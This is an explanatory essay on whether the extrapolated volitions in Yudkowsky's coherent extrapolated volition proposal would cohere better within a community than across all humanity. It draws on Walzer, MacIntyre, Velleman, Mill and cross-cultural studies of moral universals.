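# Do extrapolated volitions cohere better within a community than across all of humanity?

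## What it means for extrapolated volitions to cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do, assuming its builders can give it any goal they choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on those wishes where the wishes agree, rather than follow a list of moral rules written by its builders.

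Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is about the extrapolated volition of all humankind. Some later writers have suspected that a smaller group, such as people who share a history, a language and institutions, would agree more. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "agree" means, which Yudkowsky defines fairly specifically in the paper.

### Volition and extrapolation

Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want given better knowledge and reflection. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

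Extrapolation means working out a person's volition by modelling how their wishes would change under stated improvements. Fred's case requires so little modelling that a helper would hardly notice doing it. The same is true of an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so the helper brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it after looking inside.

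The proposed AI would go much further. It would model each person's mind and estimate what would happen if that mind gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. The 2004 formula lists these improvements in terms Yudkowsky admits are poetic.

- **"Knew more."** Fred learns which box holds the diamond and asks for box B.
- **"Thought faster."** Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought the same person would see, and prefer, a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches this clause to cover thinking smarter as well.
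- **"Were more the people we wished we were."** Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. It also shows that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is no part of Fred's volition.
- **"Had grown up farther together."** The AI models people as they influence one another, and not each of them alone in a padded cell.

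Another clause lets people decide which of their own desires count. For example, someone who despises his envy might not want the AI to take it into account.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three quantities that can make a volition harder to extrapolate. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them, but later writers on the proposal have kept them.

*Spread* is unpredictability in what a person's extrapolated volition would be. If we can say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread. Extrapolating further can reduce spread. For example, a person who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Extrapolating further can also increase spread if someone has not settled what kind of person to become, because hundreds of later choices depend on that decision.

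*Muddle* is self-contradiction within a person's extrapolated volition. Given a banana, Fred would not want it; denied one, he would complain indignantly.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, the person would need a long education and much argument before the conclusion looked obvious. Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At long distance, the person would find the volition incomprehensible rather than shocking.

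All three terms start from a single person, and none measures disagreement between people. A village could consist entirely of clear-headed, predictable people who want opposite things. A population can also be predictable even when its members disagree. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might forecast humankind more reliably than it could forecast any one person, and imagines it reporting with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition. That forecast has very little spread, even though roughly a fifth of humanity would not accept the proposition.

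### Coherence

Extrapolated volitions cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree and strong disagreement does not offset that agreement. Coherence increases as more people actively agree on a wish, and as they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though opponents whose own wishes are muddled reduce it less. People who do not care count neither for nor against.

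A majority's preference does not always prevail. In Yudkowsky's example, 60% of humanity has a minor, muddled preference and 10% has a strong, unmuddled preference against it, and the 10% might cancel the 60%. He doesn't specify how to weigh the number of people against the strength of their preferences. If, for illustration, the AI multiplied the number of people by how much they care, the 10% would cancel the 60% by caring six times as much. They would probably need less than that, partly because the majority's preference is muddled and partly because Yudkowsky adds that coherence should be easier to counter than to create.

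Arbital applies the same reasoning to animals. In a world that a superintelligence had made rich, most people would gain very little from hurting animals, so strong opposition from a small group should be enough to prevent it.

The AI also needs less agreement to keep the world out of a narrow range of futures than to steer the world into one. In Arbital's examples, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, however their volitions were extrapolated, but the same people might never agree on the best pizza topping.

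The rule is provisional. A few pages after stating it, Yudkowsky reclassifies it as a guess about what would make a pleasant world to live in, and says the first version of the system might do without it because a demand for near-unanimity could block later improvements. The word "coherent" in the name describes what the AI should act on and does not predict how far volitions will cohere. The entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, reproduces a note in which Yudkowsky explains that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of what it extrapolates, which leaves open how large those parts would be.

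Coherence is also different from decency, though people arguing about CEV often conflate the two. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that the vast majority of people, dictators included, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings. He also allows that people may diverge radically as they reflect. Both could be true, because eight billion people might have kind plans for the world that cannot all be carried out.

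### The claim in dispute

An extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In the 2004 proposal, the base is all living humans, then about six billion people. Arbital defends that choice mainly on grounds of fairness, since leaving people out is a way of being a jerk to them, and peace, since "everyone now alive" is a simple line that rival parties could accept. These may be good reasons, but they have no bearing on whether everyone's extrapolated volitions would agree.

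*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 LessWrong post from a since-deleted account, proposes a smaller base for CEV, a select group such as Nobel Prize winners. It argues, among other things, that a fairly homogeneous group, with similar ideas and few conflicting goals, would minimise muddle and spread. That is not quite right on Yudkowsky's definitions, because people who resemble one another can each be thoroughly self-contradictory, perhaps in the same way. Their resemblance might reduce conflict between them, so the argument is better put as one about coherence.

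Sołoducha uses a different kind of group in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Sołoducha draws on its results to suggest a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition".

A community here means a group of people who share a history, a language and institutions. Iceland is both a community and a state, but a community need not have its own state. The Catholics of Belfast, for example, share a city and a language with their Protestant neighbours but have their own church, schools and memory of the conflict between the two groups. Groups fit the definition to different degrees, and Nobel laureates hardly fit it at all. State borders are an unreliable guide to how well a group fits. India is one state with many languages and several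 large religions, and it fits less well than some of the groups inside it.

The claim is that the extrapolated volitions of a typical community's members cohere better than those of humanity as a whole, when both are extrapolated by the same method. The community has to be typical because anyone free to pick the members could assemble a group that agrees, and a base of one person contains no disagreement between people. The comparison also has to use the share of each group that agrees, not the number of people. Under the 2004 rule, coherence grows with the number of people who agree, so taken literally the rule would rate humanity as more coherent than Iceland on almost anything, because humanity can supply more people who agree.

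"Cohere better" can still mean three different things.

*Wider agreement* is agreement on more questions. Icelanders might agree on which language their schools should use and how to treat the country's old literature, as well as on everything that all of humanity agrees on. Such questions are hard to count, though, because one broad question can be split into any number of narrow ones, and some, such as the language of Icelandic schools, hardly arise for most of the world.

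*Stronger agreement* means more agreement on the same matters, either because a larger share of the group holds a wish, they care about it more, or fewer people strongly oppose it. A community could have wider agreement than humanity without having stronger agreement. For example, its members might agree on many local questions that divide the rest of the world, but be no more united against murder than anyone else.

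*Earlier agreement* is agreement after less extrapolation. Suppose two groups would both eventually conclude that some common practice is cruel, one after a short explanation and the other only after years of study. Members of each group would end up agreeing equally with one another, but the second group's conclusion is further from what its members now think, and the AI has to rely on a longer chain of guesses to predict it.

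Armstrong (2014) gives another reason why the amount of extrapolation matters, arguing in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that coherence gets harder the more one extrapolates. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike in daily life. Their ideologies have more influence on how they would vote, and the most on how they would redesign the universe if they could. If Armstrong is right, a group that agrees early might stop agreeing after further reflection, so it could have earlier agreement without the other two kinds. Yudkowsky, however, expects better knowledge and thinking to remove at least the disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning.

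A survey of what people value today measures agreement before any extrapolation. It is therefore fairly direct evidence of how early a group might agree, but much weaker evidence of how widely or strongly its members would agree after long reflection.

One position is that extrapolated volitions would cohere better within a community than across humanity, because people who share a history, a language and institutions start closer together and would stay closer as the AI extrapolated their volitions. A second is that a community would cohere little or no better than humanity, because the differences between communities rest largely on mistakes and accidents that extrapolation would remove. A third is that neither would cohere, because individuals differ so deeply, even among neighbours, that extrapolation would leave both groups with little agreement to act on.

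## The case for the community

Members of a community agree on many things that strangers don't, but their extrapolated volitions might not cohere better, because extrapolation might remove the beliefs and habits they share. The case for the community therefore needs a reason why people who start out alike would still be alike after learning more and thinking longer. Several political theorists and moral philosophers offer possible reasons. They were not writing about AI, so applying their claims to extrapolated volitions requires an inference, sometimes a long one.

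### A shared moral vocabulary

In late 1989 the American political theorist Michael Walzer saw a television clip of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech culture and had never experienced what the marchers were protesting against, but he understood the signs at once and felt he could have carried one. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he asks why this was so easy.

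Walzer answers that the marchers used their signs to ask for very little that an outsider could dispute. They wanted their leaders to stop lying, the police to stop making arbitrary arrests, and party officials to lose their privileges. They were not marching for a theory of truth or a particular distribution of income, and would probably have disagreed about both. Later they would have to design a health system and decide whether Czechs and Slovaks should stay in one state. Walzer expects them to answer such questions by looking for what fits their own history, without asking the rest of the world to do the same.

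Michael Walzer calls the moral ideas people use within their own society "thick", meaning detailed and bound up with a particular language, religion and past. The ideas that outsiders also recognise are "thin", and are mostly condemnations. When the prophet Isaiah denounces "grinding the face of the poor", readers everywhere can see that it is wrong, but they disagree about what treating the poor justly would involve.

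Walzer argues that morality is thick from the beginning, and that people pick out its thin parts on special occasions, such as a confrontation with a tyrant. He rejects the idea that thin morality came first and each culture built on it, though he had earlier used a similar image himself. If that idea were right, an AI that removed the local additions would find the same foundation under everyone. In *Nation and Universe* (1989), a pair of lectures, Walzer looks for a single set of principles of justice at the core of every morality and finds only overlapping sets with a family resemblance. The idea of respect, for example, appears in different places as honour, dignity, worth, standing or esteem, and nobody could treat everyone in accordance with all of them. He thinks nations can learn from one another, but that their histories "probably do not converge".

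The argument for the community has three premises. First, people's wishes about how to live depend on thick ideas. Second, members of a community share those ideas, while humanity shares only thin ones. Third, extrapolation develops the ideas a person already has and does not replace them with another culture's. On these premises, a Czech who thought for years about fair medical care would develop ideas that other Czechs share and people in Rangoon may not. If all three premises are right, a community should have wider agreement than humanity.

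But people can share ideas without sharing opinions. Czechs and Slovaks could follow each other's arguments about whether to stay together, in closely related languages, and just over three years after the march they had two states. Walzer writes that "with thickness comes qualification, compromise, complexity, and disagreement", and he thinks people make their thin demands with the most passion. This weakens the case for the community because, under Yudkowsky's rule, coherence increases with strength of feeling, so the wishes most likely to cohere may be the thin ones, which belong to everyone.

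A shared vocabulary still matters, because people can agree on a detailed question only if they all have the ideas needed to ask it. Outsiders who lack those ideas will mostly have no wish either way. So thick morality makes wider agreement possible, but isn't enough to produce it.

### Different ways of thinking better

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that there is no single standard of careful thought about how to live. He argues that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions, which develop them over centuries. This is a reason to doubt that careful thought would lead everyone to the same conclusions, whatever vocabulary they started with.

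Quinn (1991), reviewing MacIntyre's book in *MacIntyre, Whose Justice?*, describes it as a tale of three cities. In Athens, Aristotle treats justice as mainly a matter of what people deserve, which only a city with an agreed view of the good life can determine. In medieval Rome, Aquinas combines Aristotle with Christian theology, and the resulting conception of justice would condemn much of ordinary capitalist finance. In Edinburgh, Hume makes reason the servant of the passions and treats justice as a way to ensure that people satisfy their passions to mutual benefit. The three philosophers disagree about what is just and also about what reason can do. Aristotle and Aquinas think it can direct the passions, and Hume denies this. MacIntyre argues that no examples of human behaviour could settle the matter, because nobody can describe them without already using some theory.

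This bears directly on CEV. In Yudkowsky's banana example it is obvious what better thinking is. It is much less obvious for a question such as whether a bank's profits are just. A follower of Aquinas who got better at thinking, by that person's own lights, would get better at thinking like Aquinas. The argument for the community is then:

1. What counts as better reasoning about how to live depends on a tradition.
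2. The AI improves each person's reasoning by that person's own standards.
3. Members of a community share a tradition, and humanity as a whole does not.

It would follow that further thought moves members of the same community in roughly the same direction and members of different communities in different directions. Extrapolation would then itself create differences between communities, and more of it would not remove them. If sound, this argument would support the community more strongly than any other. Someone could reject the second premise and have the AI apply one standard to everybody, but its builders would then have to choose the standard, and CEV was supposed to spare them such choices.

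The first premise needs qualifying. MacIntyre allows that a tradition can enter an "epistemological crisis", in which it fails by its own standards because it stops making progress on problems its followers recognise. If a rival tradition can explain the failure in terms those followers accept, and solve the problems that defeated them, they have a good reason to change sides. So reflection can bring traditions together, but it doesn't always. Quinn quotes MacIntyre's admission that rival traditions have coexisted "for very long periods" without settling their differences, and he sees no prospect of Aristotle's followers defeating Kant's, or the reverse, in the foreseeable future.

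It is hard to know how much that should reassure the community. A very long period for human beings might not be long for an AI that can model centuries of thought. The AI might find crises that the traditions have not reached yet, or find that some traditions never reach a crisis.

MacIntyre's critics have mostly worried that his theory ends in relativism. Seipel's *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that it doesn't. This dispute hardly matters for comparing communities with humanity. If the critics are right, some disagreements between traditions have no rational solution, which would, if anything, increase the community's advantage.

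The third premise is the weak one because, as MacIntyre himself insists, most modern communities do not have a single tradition. In passages reprinted in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*, he writes that many people learn to think with "an amalgam of social and cultural fragments" from sources that include Puritans, Catholics, Jews, the French and Scottish Enlightenments, and two kinds of liberalism. He contrasts readers of the New York Times with evangelical congregations. The readers consider the congregations unenlightened, while the congregations see the readers as another community of faith that doesn't recognize itself as one. The two groups mostly share a country, a language and a constitution, but if MacIntyre is right about traditions, more thought could drive them further apart. Thomists in Manila and Kraków, by contrast, would share standards of reasoning but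 not a language or state.

A religious community fits the third premise better than a nation does, but even a religious tradition contains much argument. A reviewer of MacIntyre in The New York Review of Books recalls Aristotle's discussion of legal change and imagines the people of Cyme, a Greek city, arguing about the merits of their ancient laws. Two later writers extend this point to culture in general. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib argues that a culture looks unified mainly to outsiders, while its members live with competing accounts of what it is. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating cultures as neat packages, because what is presented as a culture's tradition may be one faction's version of it.

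The AI would extrapolate the volitions of individual people, not an official version of their tradition. Suppose a woman rejects her community's marriage rules because they conflict with what the same community taught her about fairness. She is as much a product of its tradition as the elders who defend the rules. We can't tell from their shared tradition whether more thought would lead the elders to agree with her or give both sides better arguments.

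### Making sense to the neighbours

The American philosopher J. David Velleman starts from everyday dealings between people in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013). He argues that people need one another's company, and that to have it they must make sense of one another quickly. The practical way to do this is to assume that other people believe and want roughly what you do. They assume the same about you, so you need to live up to it. Velleman compares this to being the computer in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Someone who fails may strike others as mentally ill or "just too weird to bother with".

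People can be eccentric within limits. A person may have an odd sense of humour, but laughing at manhole covers is too strange to count as one. Collecting bottle caps is harmless, partly because the collector can do it at home. For the most part, though, people need to take seriously, and be offended by, the same things as those around them.

Communities therefore converge on ordinary ways of feeling and acting, and different communities converge on different ones. Velleman's example is Greenwich Village, where people admire widely cited scholars but not widely viewed televangelists. He thinks these shared attitudes give reasons their force. If you live among people who admire scholars, being widely cited is a reason to admire Hannah Arendt. A community that wants to change must find its reasons in the way of life it already has, so "where it ends up depends on where it began". Two communities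 could both improve, judged by how well their members understand one another, without coming to resemble each other.

The argument applies to CEV only if the AI would model people growing up mainly among those they already live with. Neighbours in the model would then still feel pressure to make sense to one another. This would keep their views close as they developed, while distant communities developed their views separately.

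This pressure may not produce much agreement. Neighbours have to understand each other, but people can understand a view and still detest it, as supporters of opposing political parties sometimes do. Velleman asks only that eccentric attitudes come from "a fairly limited set of alternatives". A limited set gives the AI fewer possibilities to consider for each person, which should reduce spread, but coherence would require people to settle on the same alternative.

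The agreement also might not survive once people understood where it came from. Kauppinen (2015), in a review also titled *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, denies that showing an attitude or action to be ordinary is enough to justify it, even to the people who share it. If the police ordinarily arrest black people brutally, the problem is that this is ordinary. Kauppinen adds that people often offer reasons they expect any reasonable person to accept, not only their neighbours.

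Velleman asks his readers to imagine a community that admires people for being rich. Suppose the AI extrapolates what one member would want if she learned that she admires the rich because everyone around her does, and because this makes her easier to understand. She might not mind, or she might be embarrassed and wish she could stop, and Yudkowsky's formula lets people decide which of their desires count. Velleman would reply that her embarrassment also needs reasons, and that she will find them among the other attitudes her community shares. That seems right, but her neighbours may not find the same reasons.

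A bigger difficulty for the community is that the pressure acts wherever people interact. Velleman defines a community as people who regularly deal with one another, and he admits in a note that some people belong to more than one. A nurse from Kerala who works in Dubai has to make sense to her parents, her church, her patients and the other nurses on her ward, who may come from a dozen countries. Velleman also considers a future in which everyone must be ready to deal with just about anyone. He says a global way of life might then develop, and cultural diversity would vanish. An AI that modelled all of humanity growing up in contact with one another would be modelling something close to that future. Everyone would end up with the same way of life, though the starting point would still influence which one.

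So Velleman's argument favours the community as long as people deal mostly with other members of it. It gives a reason to expect agreement there earlier than across all of humanity, but little reason to expect that advantage to be permanent.

### Public opinion and institutions

The oldest of these arguments is about government. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill claims that free institutions are "next to impossible" in a country that contains several nationalities. He defines a nationality as a group of people with common sympathies who cooperate more willingly with each other than with outsiders and want their own government. Language, religion and descent all help to create a nationality, but shared political history helps most, because it gives people the same events to be proud or ashamed of.

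Without this fellow-feeling, and especially without a common language, Mill thinks a country cannot form the "united public opinion" that representative government needs. Each part of the country trusts different leaders, reads different books and newspapers, and doesn't know what opinions circulate in the others. The same events affect each part differently. Each also fears the others more than it fears the government, so one nationality's anger at a policy is enough to make another support it. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argues in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) that most citizens of modern democracies are comfortable debating politics only in their own language, so a debate that includes more than an elite has to take place in the language people speak at home.

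Mill was explaining how a country can govern itself. To conclude that its people will also come to want the same things, we need two further premises. One is that people who can follow the same debate will persuade each other of something. The other is that institutions people trust can end a dispute, because the losers accept the result and their descendants eventually stop minding. The English once fought a civil war partly over whether the king could raise taxes without Parliament, and hardly anyone in England now wants to reopen the question. A community with a long history may have settled many questions in this way.

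Mill's remarks about hostility also matter, since strong opposition can cancel agreement under Yudkowsky's rule. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, the LessWrong post that proposes a smaller base, treats hostility as a fairly minor problem. It predicts, for example, that the mutual hatred of Indians and Pakistanis would cancel out, leaving their shared preferences as a strong signal. If Mill is right, the hatred might not cancel so cleanly. When people support a policy because it hurts a rival, their hatred has spread to matters on which the two sides could have agreed. But many of them would presumably like to hate less, as Fred did, and extrapolation would take that into account.

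Extrapolation would also remove much of what Mill describes. Separate newspapers and languages divide people by keeping them ignorant of each other's opinions, but the AI is supposed to work out what people would want if they knew more. It could model what a Finn would want after hearing every argument made in Tamil. Memories of pride and humiliation would be harder to remove. Two people may know every fact about a war and still feel differently about it because one's grandparents won and the other's lost.

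Mill concludes that none of the usual causes of the sympathies he describes is indispensable or always sufficient. Switzerland had a strong national feeling in his day despite its different languages and religions. The Flemish and Walloon provinces of Belgium felt closer to each other than the Flemish did to Holland or the Walloons to France. Sicily felt quite distinct from Naples, though the two had the same religion and almost the same language. These exceptions are compatible with the community thesis, which is about typical communities. But they mean that what a group shares is an uncertain guide to how well its members get on.

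Mill also didn't think nationalities were permanent. He thought their blending benefited the human race, and that different peoples under a government that favoured none of them often came to feel like fellow-countrymen within a few generations. If institutions can do that for several peoples, a supporter of the species-wide base may ask why they couldn't eventually do it for all.

Mill's own forecasts are a reason for some caution. He thought that just treatment was quickly wearing away Irish resentment of England, and that "next to nothing" still divided the two peoples except the memory of the past and a difference of religion. About sixty years later, most of Ireland left the United Kingdom. He also thought that the peoples of Hungary were growing ready for an equal union, but after the First World War Hungary lost most of its Slovak, Croat and Romanian districts. Memory and religion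 seem to have mattered more than he supposed. Someone who shares Mill's optimism could answer that neither the Irish nor the Slovaks ever got the equal treatment he assumed. Both cases also involve ordinary people under ordinary governments, so they show how persistent such differences are before extrapolation and only hint at what would happen after it.

### A clearer signal

The case for basing CEV on a smaller group is partly an engineering argument. According to the selective-base post, a homogeneous group would make it easier to design a system that outputs anything at all, because fewer wishes would cancel out and the AI would have more left to act on. Another concern in the post is that a large base could lose some values. For example, the ability to "take joy in the merely real" might be common among scientists but disappear among humanity's other wishes.

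The post's example, Nobel laureates (preferably excluding peace prize winners), is not a community in the relevant sense. A chemist from Kyoto and a novelist from Lima may have little in common besides the prize. Laureates do not share a thick morality, they rarely have to make sense to each other, and they follow different national debates. The scientists among them share standards of reasoning, but mainly about science.

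According to the post, laureates would agree because they probably resemble one another, or because whoever sets up the system can choose laureates who do. This is an argument for choosing people who are alike, but most people are born into their communities, which include dissidents, cranks and criminals. The post therefore supports the claim that a typical community coheres better only if Walzer, MacIntyre, Velleman or Mill can show that people who weren't selected for likeness become alike by living together. If the laureates did turn out to cohere, that would count slightly against the importance of community, because they have no common language or history.

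People who are alike can also have conflicting goals. Two brothers with the same upbringing and values may both want the family farm, which no stranger on another continent wants. Members of a community live close together and often compete for the same land, jobs and offices. An AI might find a way to satisfy both brothers, but it would have to deal with a conflict that exists because they are so similar.

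A commenter on the post raises a simpler objection. Laureates differ from other people mainly in being cleverer, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer, so extrapolation would give everyone else the same advantage. The objection partly applies to communities. If the people of a well-educated country agree about vaccines because they know more about them, extrapolation would give everyone else the same knowledge. But if they agree about how to commemorate a war because their families fought on the same side, it is much less clear that extrapolation would make outsiders agree with them.

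The post concedes part of this, allowing that someone with little education who learned more and thought faster might end up "in exactly the same place" as the Nobel laureates. It recommends the select group as insurance in case the programmers build the extrapolation badly. A community could serve the same purpose if its members do start closer together. An AI that could extrapolate only a little, or only clumsily, would probably leave them closer together than it left humanity, so the community would agree sooner. The better the AI became at extrapolating, the less that head start would matter, unless MacIntyre is right that better thinking leads different traditions to different conclusions.

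## The case for humanity as a whole

If all human beings would want something after extrapolation, the members of every community would want it too. A long list of wishes common to the species therefore can't show, on its own, that humanity coheres as well as a community does, because the community may agree on other things too. Anyone who defends using all of humanity as the base also has to argue that extrapolation would eliminate most of those further agreements, or that they concern fairly minor things.

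In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky responds to people who asked how the AI would force volitions to cohere. He answers that it wouldn't, and that if humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail safely. But he also gives several reasons to expect agreement, each of which depends on an assumption about where disagreements come from.

### Disagreements that extrapolation might remove

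People sometimes disagree because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Suppose two villages quarrel over a dam because one believes it will flood its fields. If it wouldn't, the quarrel should end once everyone knows that, but only if both villages care about much the same things, such as dry fields and a steady supply of water. If the dam really would flood one village to irrigate the other, better knowledge would confirm that their interests conflict.

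Other people disagree because they have reasoned badly about how to get what they want. If they want the same result, better thinking can lead them to agree, as anyone who wants the banana in Yudkowsky's example would prefer the method with three ropes. Better thinking helps less when people want different results, and MacIntyre would add that they may not agree on what counts as better thinking.

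Yudkowsky also mentions impulses people would like to outgrow, and decisions they would rather the AI ignored. Here he has to assume that people want to improve themselves in roughly the same direction. He thinks the wish to be a better person "looks culturally universal", though he calls his own intuitions on the point worthless as reasoning. Even if everyone has this wish, people could disagree more once they became who they wished to be. A Quaker may wish he were slower to anger, while a man from a culture of honour may wish he were quicker to avenge an insult to his sister.

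In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same approach to a disagreement about abortion, which Bob thinks is wrong and Sally thinks is right. Bob may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, or he may define personhood poorly because he is confused about consciousness. He may think that God decides what is right and forbade abortion in the Bible, which Yudkowsky regards as a mistake about what morality is. Or he may have rejected the influence of his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still affects his judgment.

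The last possibility is the most relevant to communities. Extrapolation would remove the influence of Bob's upbringing because Bob disowns it. If he were grateful for his upbringing, he would keep whatever part of it did not rest on a false belief. Much of what communities teach does not rest on factual beliefs. Icelanders' fondness for the sagas, for example, is not a mistake, and few Icelanders would want to lose it.

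Yudkowsky recommends assuming that other people share our moral framework until something proves otherwise. He admits that Bob and Sally might differ in a way that no argument could resolve, but thinks this is an extreme thing to say about a fellow human. An exchange in the comments on the post looks like such a case. One reader, who avoids steak because cattle may feel pain and fear death, asks whether new facts about cattle brains could lead the two sides to agree. Another reader already accepts those facts and is happy to eat steak. Both read the same blog, so their disagreement doesn't support the case for the community either.

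Yudkowsky argues that kind wishes combine better than hateful ones. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their hostile wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser.

Hatreds cancel only if they are mutual and about equally strong, and a large majority that despises a small minority may meet little resistance. The kind wishes also have to be compatible. Gandhi hoped for an India of largely self-sufficient villages that spun their own cloth, while King campaigned for jobs and a guaranteed income in an industrial economy. They agreed that nobody should be poor or humiliated, which is the sort of thin agreement Walzer describes. The argument also implies that a community might cohere better than humanity on some of its worst wishes, because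 if the AI extrapolated only one side of a conflict, nobody would cancel that side's hatred.

Yudkowsky imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are writing an AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He thinks they would advise him to include the whole world in his extrapolation, since they could never persuade him to include only Islam, and to extrapolate far enough for everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky writes as though everyone might end up an atheist. Each side expects humanity to converge on something close to its own view. They might come to agree about whether God exists, because at least one side is wrong about that. But if people with such different beliefs can be equally confident that everyone else would come to agree with them, their confidence isn't much evidence that this would happen.

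Yudkowsky's case is more convincing for urgent needs. He guesses that the more obvious a necessity is, the more likely volitions are to converge on it, and he would like the AI to give humanity "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their own future. The United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. If 98% of humanity would want a disease gone, even a unanimous community would have only two percentage points more agreement. Most questions are less one-sided, though, and on those a community could still have wider agreement than humanity.

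### One design for every brain

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky gives a biological reason to expect people to be alike. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together. A gene that helps only in the presence of another gene has little advantage until the other gene is common. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population. The chance that someone has all six is one in a million, so the genes would almost never help anyone. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve gene by gene, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others that depend on it can spread.

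The same applies to the brain. Yudkowsky concludes that all people have the same complex mental machinery, apart from some possible differences between the sexes. He cites a list of human universals by the anthropologist Donald Brown, which includes storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people in every known culture show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions.

Some commenters on the post think this goes too far. One argues that a gene could spread even if only 20% of the population had the gene it depends on. Another suspects that several personality types persist because each does well when it is rare. If so, the same types would presumably occur in both Finland and Tamil Nadu. They would then divide people within each community as well as across humanity, so communities would have no advantage in coherence.

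If Yudkowsky is right, Finns and Tamils value different things mainly because they have learned different things. This strengthens the case for humanity as a whole, because extrapolation consists largely of further learning. If communities differed in their basic emotions, more knowledge might never make their values agree.

But people with the same mental machinery can still reach different conclusions. Almost any infant can learn any language, yet infants grow up speaking Finnish in Helsinki and Tamil in Chennai. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to claim otherwise. A commenter guessed that the post was meant as groundwork for a morality common to all humans, and objected that what all humans share cannot settle a moral dispute, because both sides have it. A reply, presumably from Yudkowsky, denies that the post had that purpose and adds that the rule does not hold for human artefacts and ideas, which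 people can redesign in large jumps. Communities differ mostly in their ideas and customs, so the biological argument has little bearing on the differences in dispute.

A defender of extrapolating from all of humanity could answer that extrapolation would give people with similar brains the same facts and arguments to reason from. They would still have different pasts, though. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, one reader gives the example of someone who dislikes beer. That person could learn to like it or never learn, and would have no reason to regret either. Another reader doubts that acquired tastes are so stable, and philosophers disagree about whether moral views work this way. If some do, people could keep the views they happened to get from their community, even after learning everything that outsiders know.

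### What sixty societies approve of

Similar brains are only indirect evidence of similar values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for more direct evidence in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from six regions. They treat morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They also note that Brown's book of human universals contains no data, so its claims still need evidence.

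Each of the 60 societies had at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third person, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They discussed their differences until they agreed. They found 962 moral judgments about the seven behaviours in 761 paragraphs, and 961 were favourable.

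The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. But in seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approve of respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
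| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 15% |

Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so some of the gaps probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down. A gap doesn't mean that a society disapproved of the value. The figure for fairness is especially low because the researchers counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing, which was common.

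*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies. The researchers made a dictionary of words associated with the seven values and used a computer to search the same archive for those words. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people get their food. Counting words is a cruder way to detect approval than having people read the texts, and the two studies share an author, a theory and an archive. Still, the larger study makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual.

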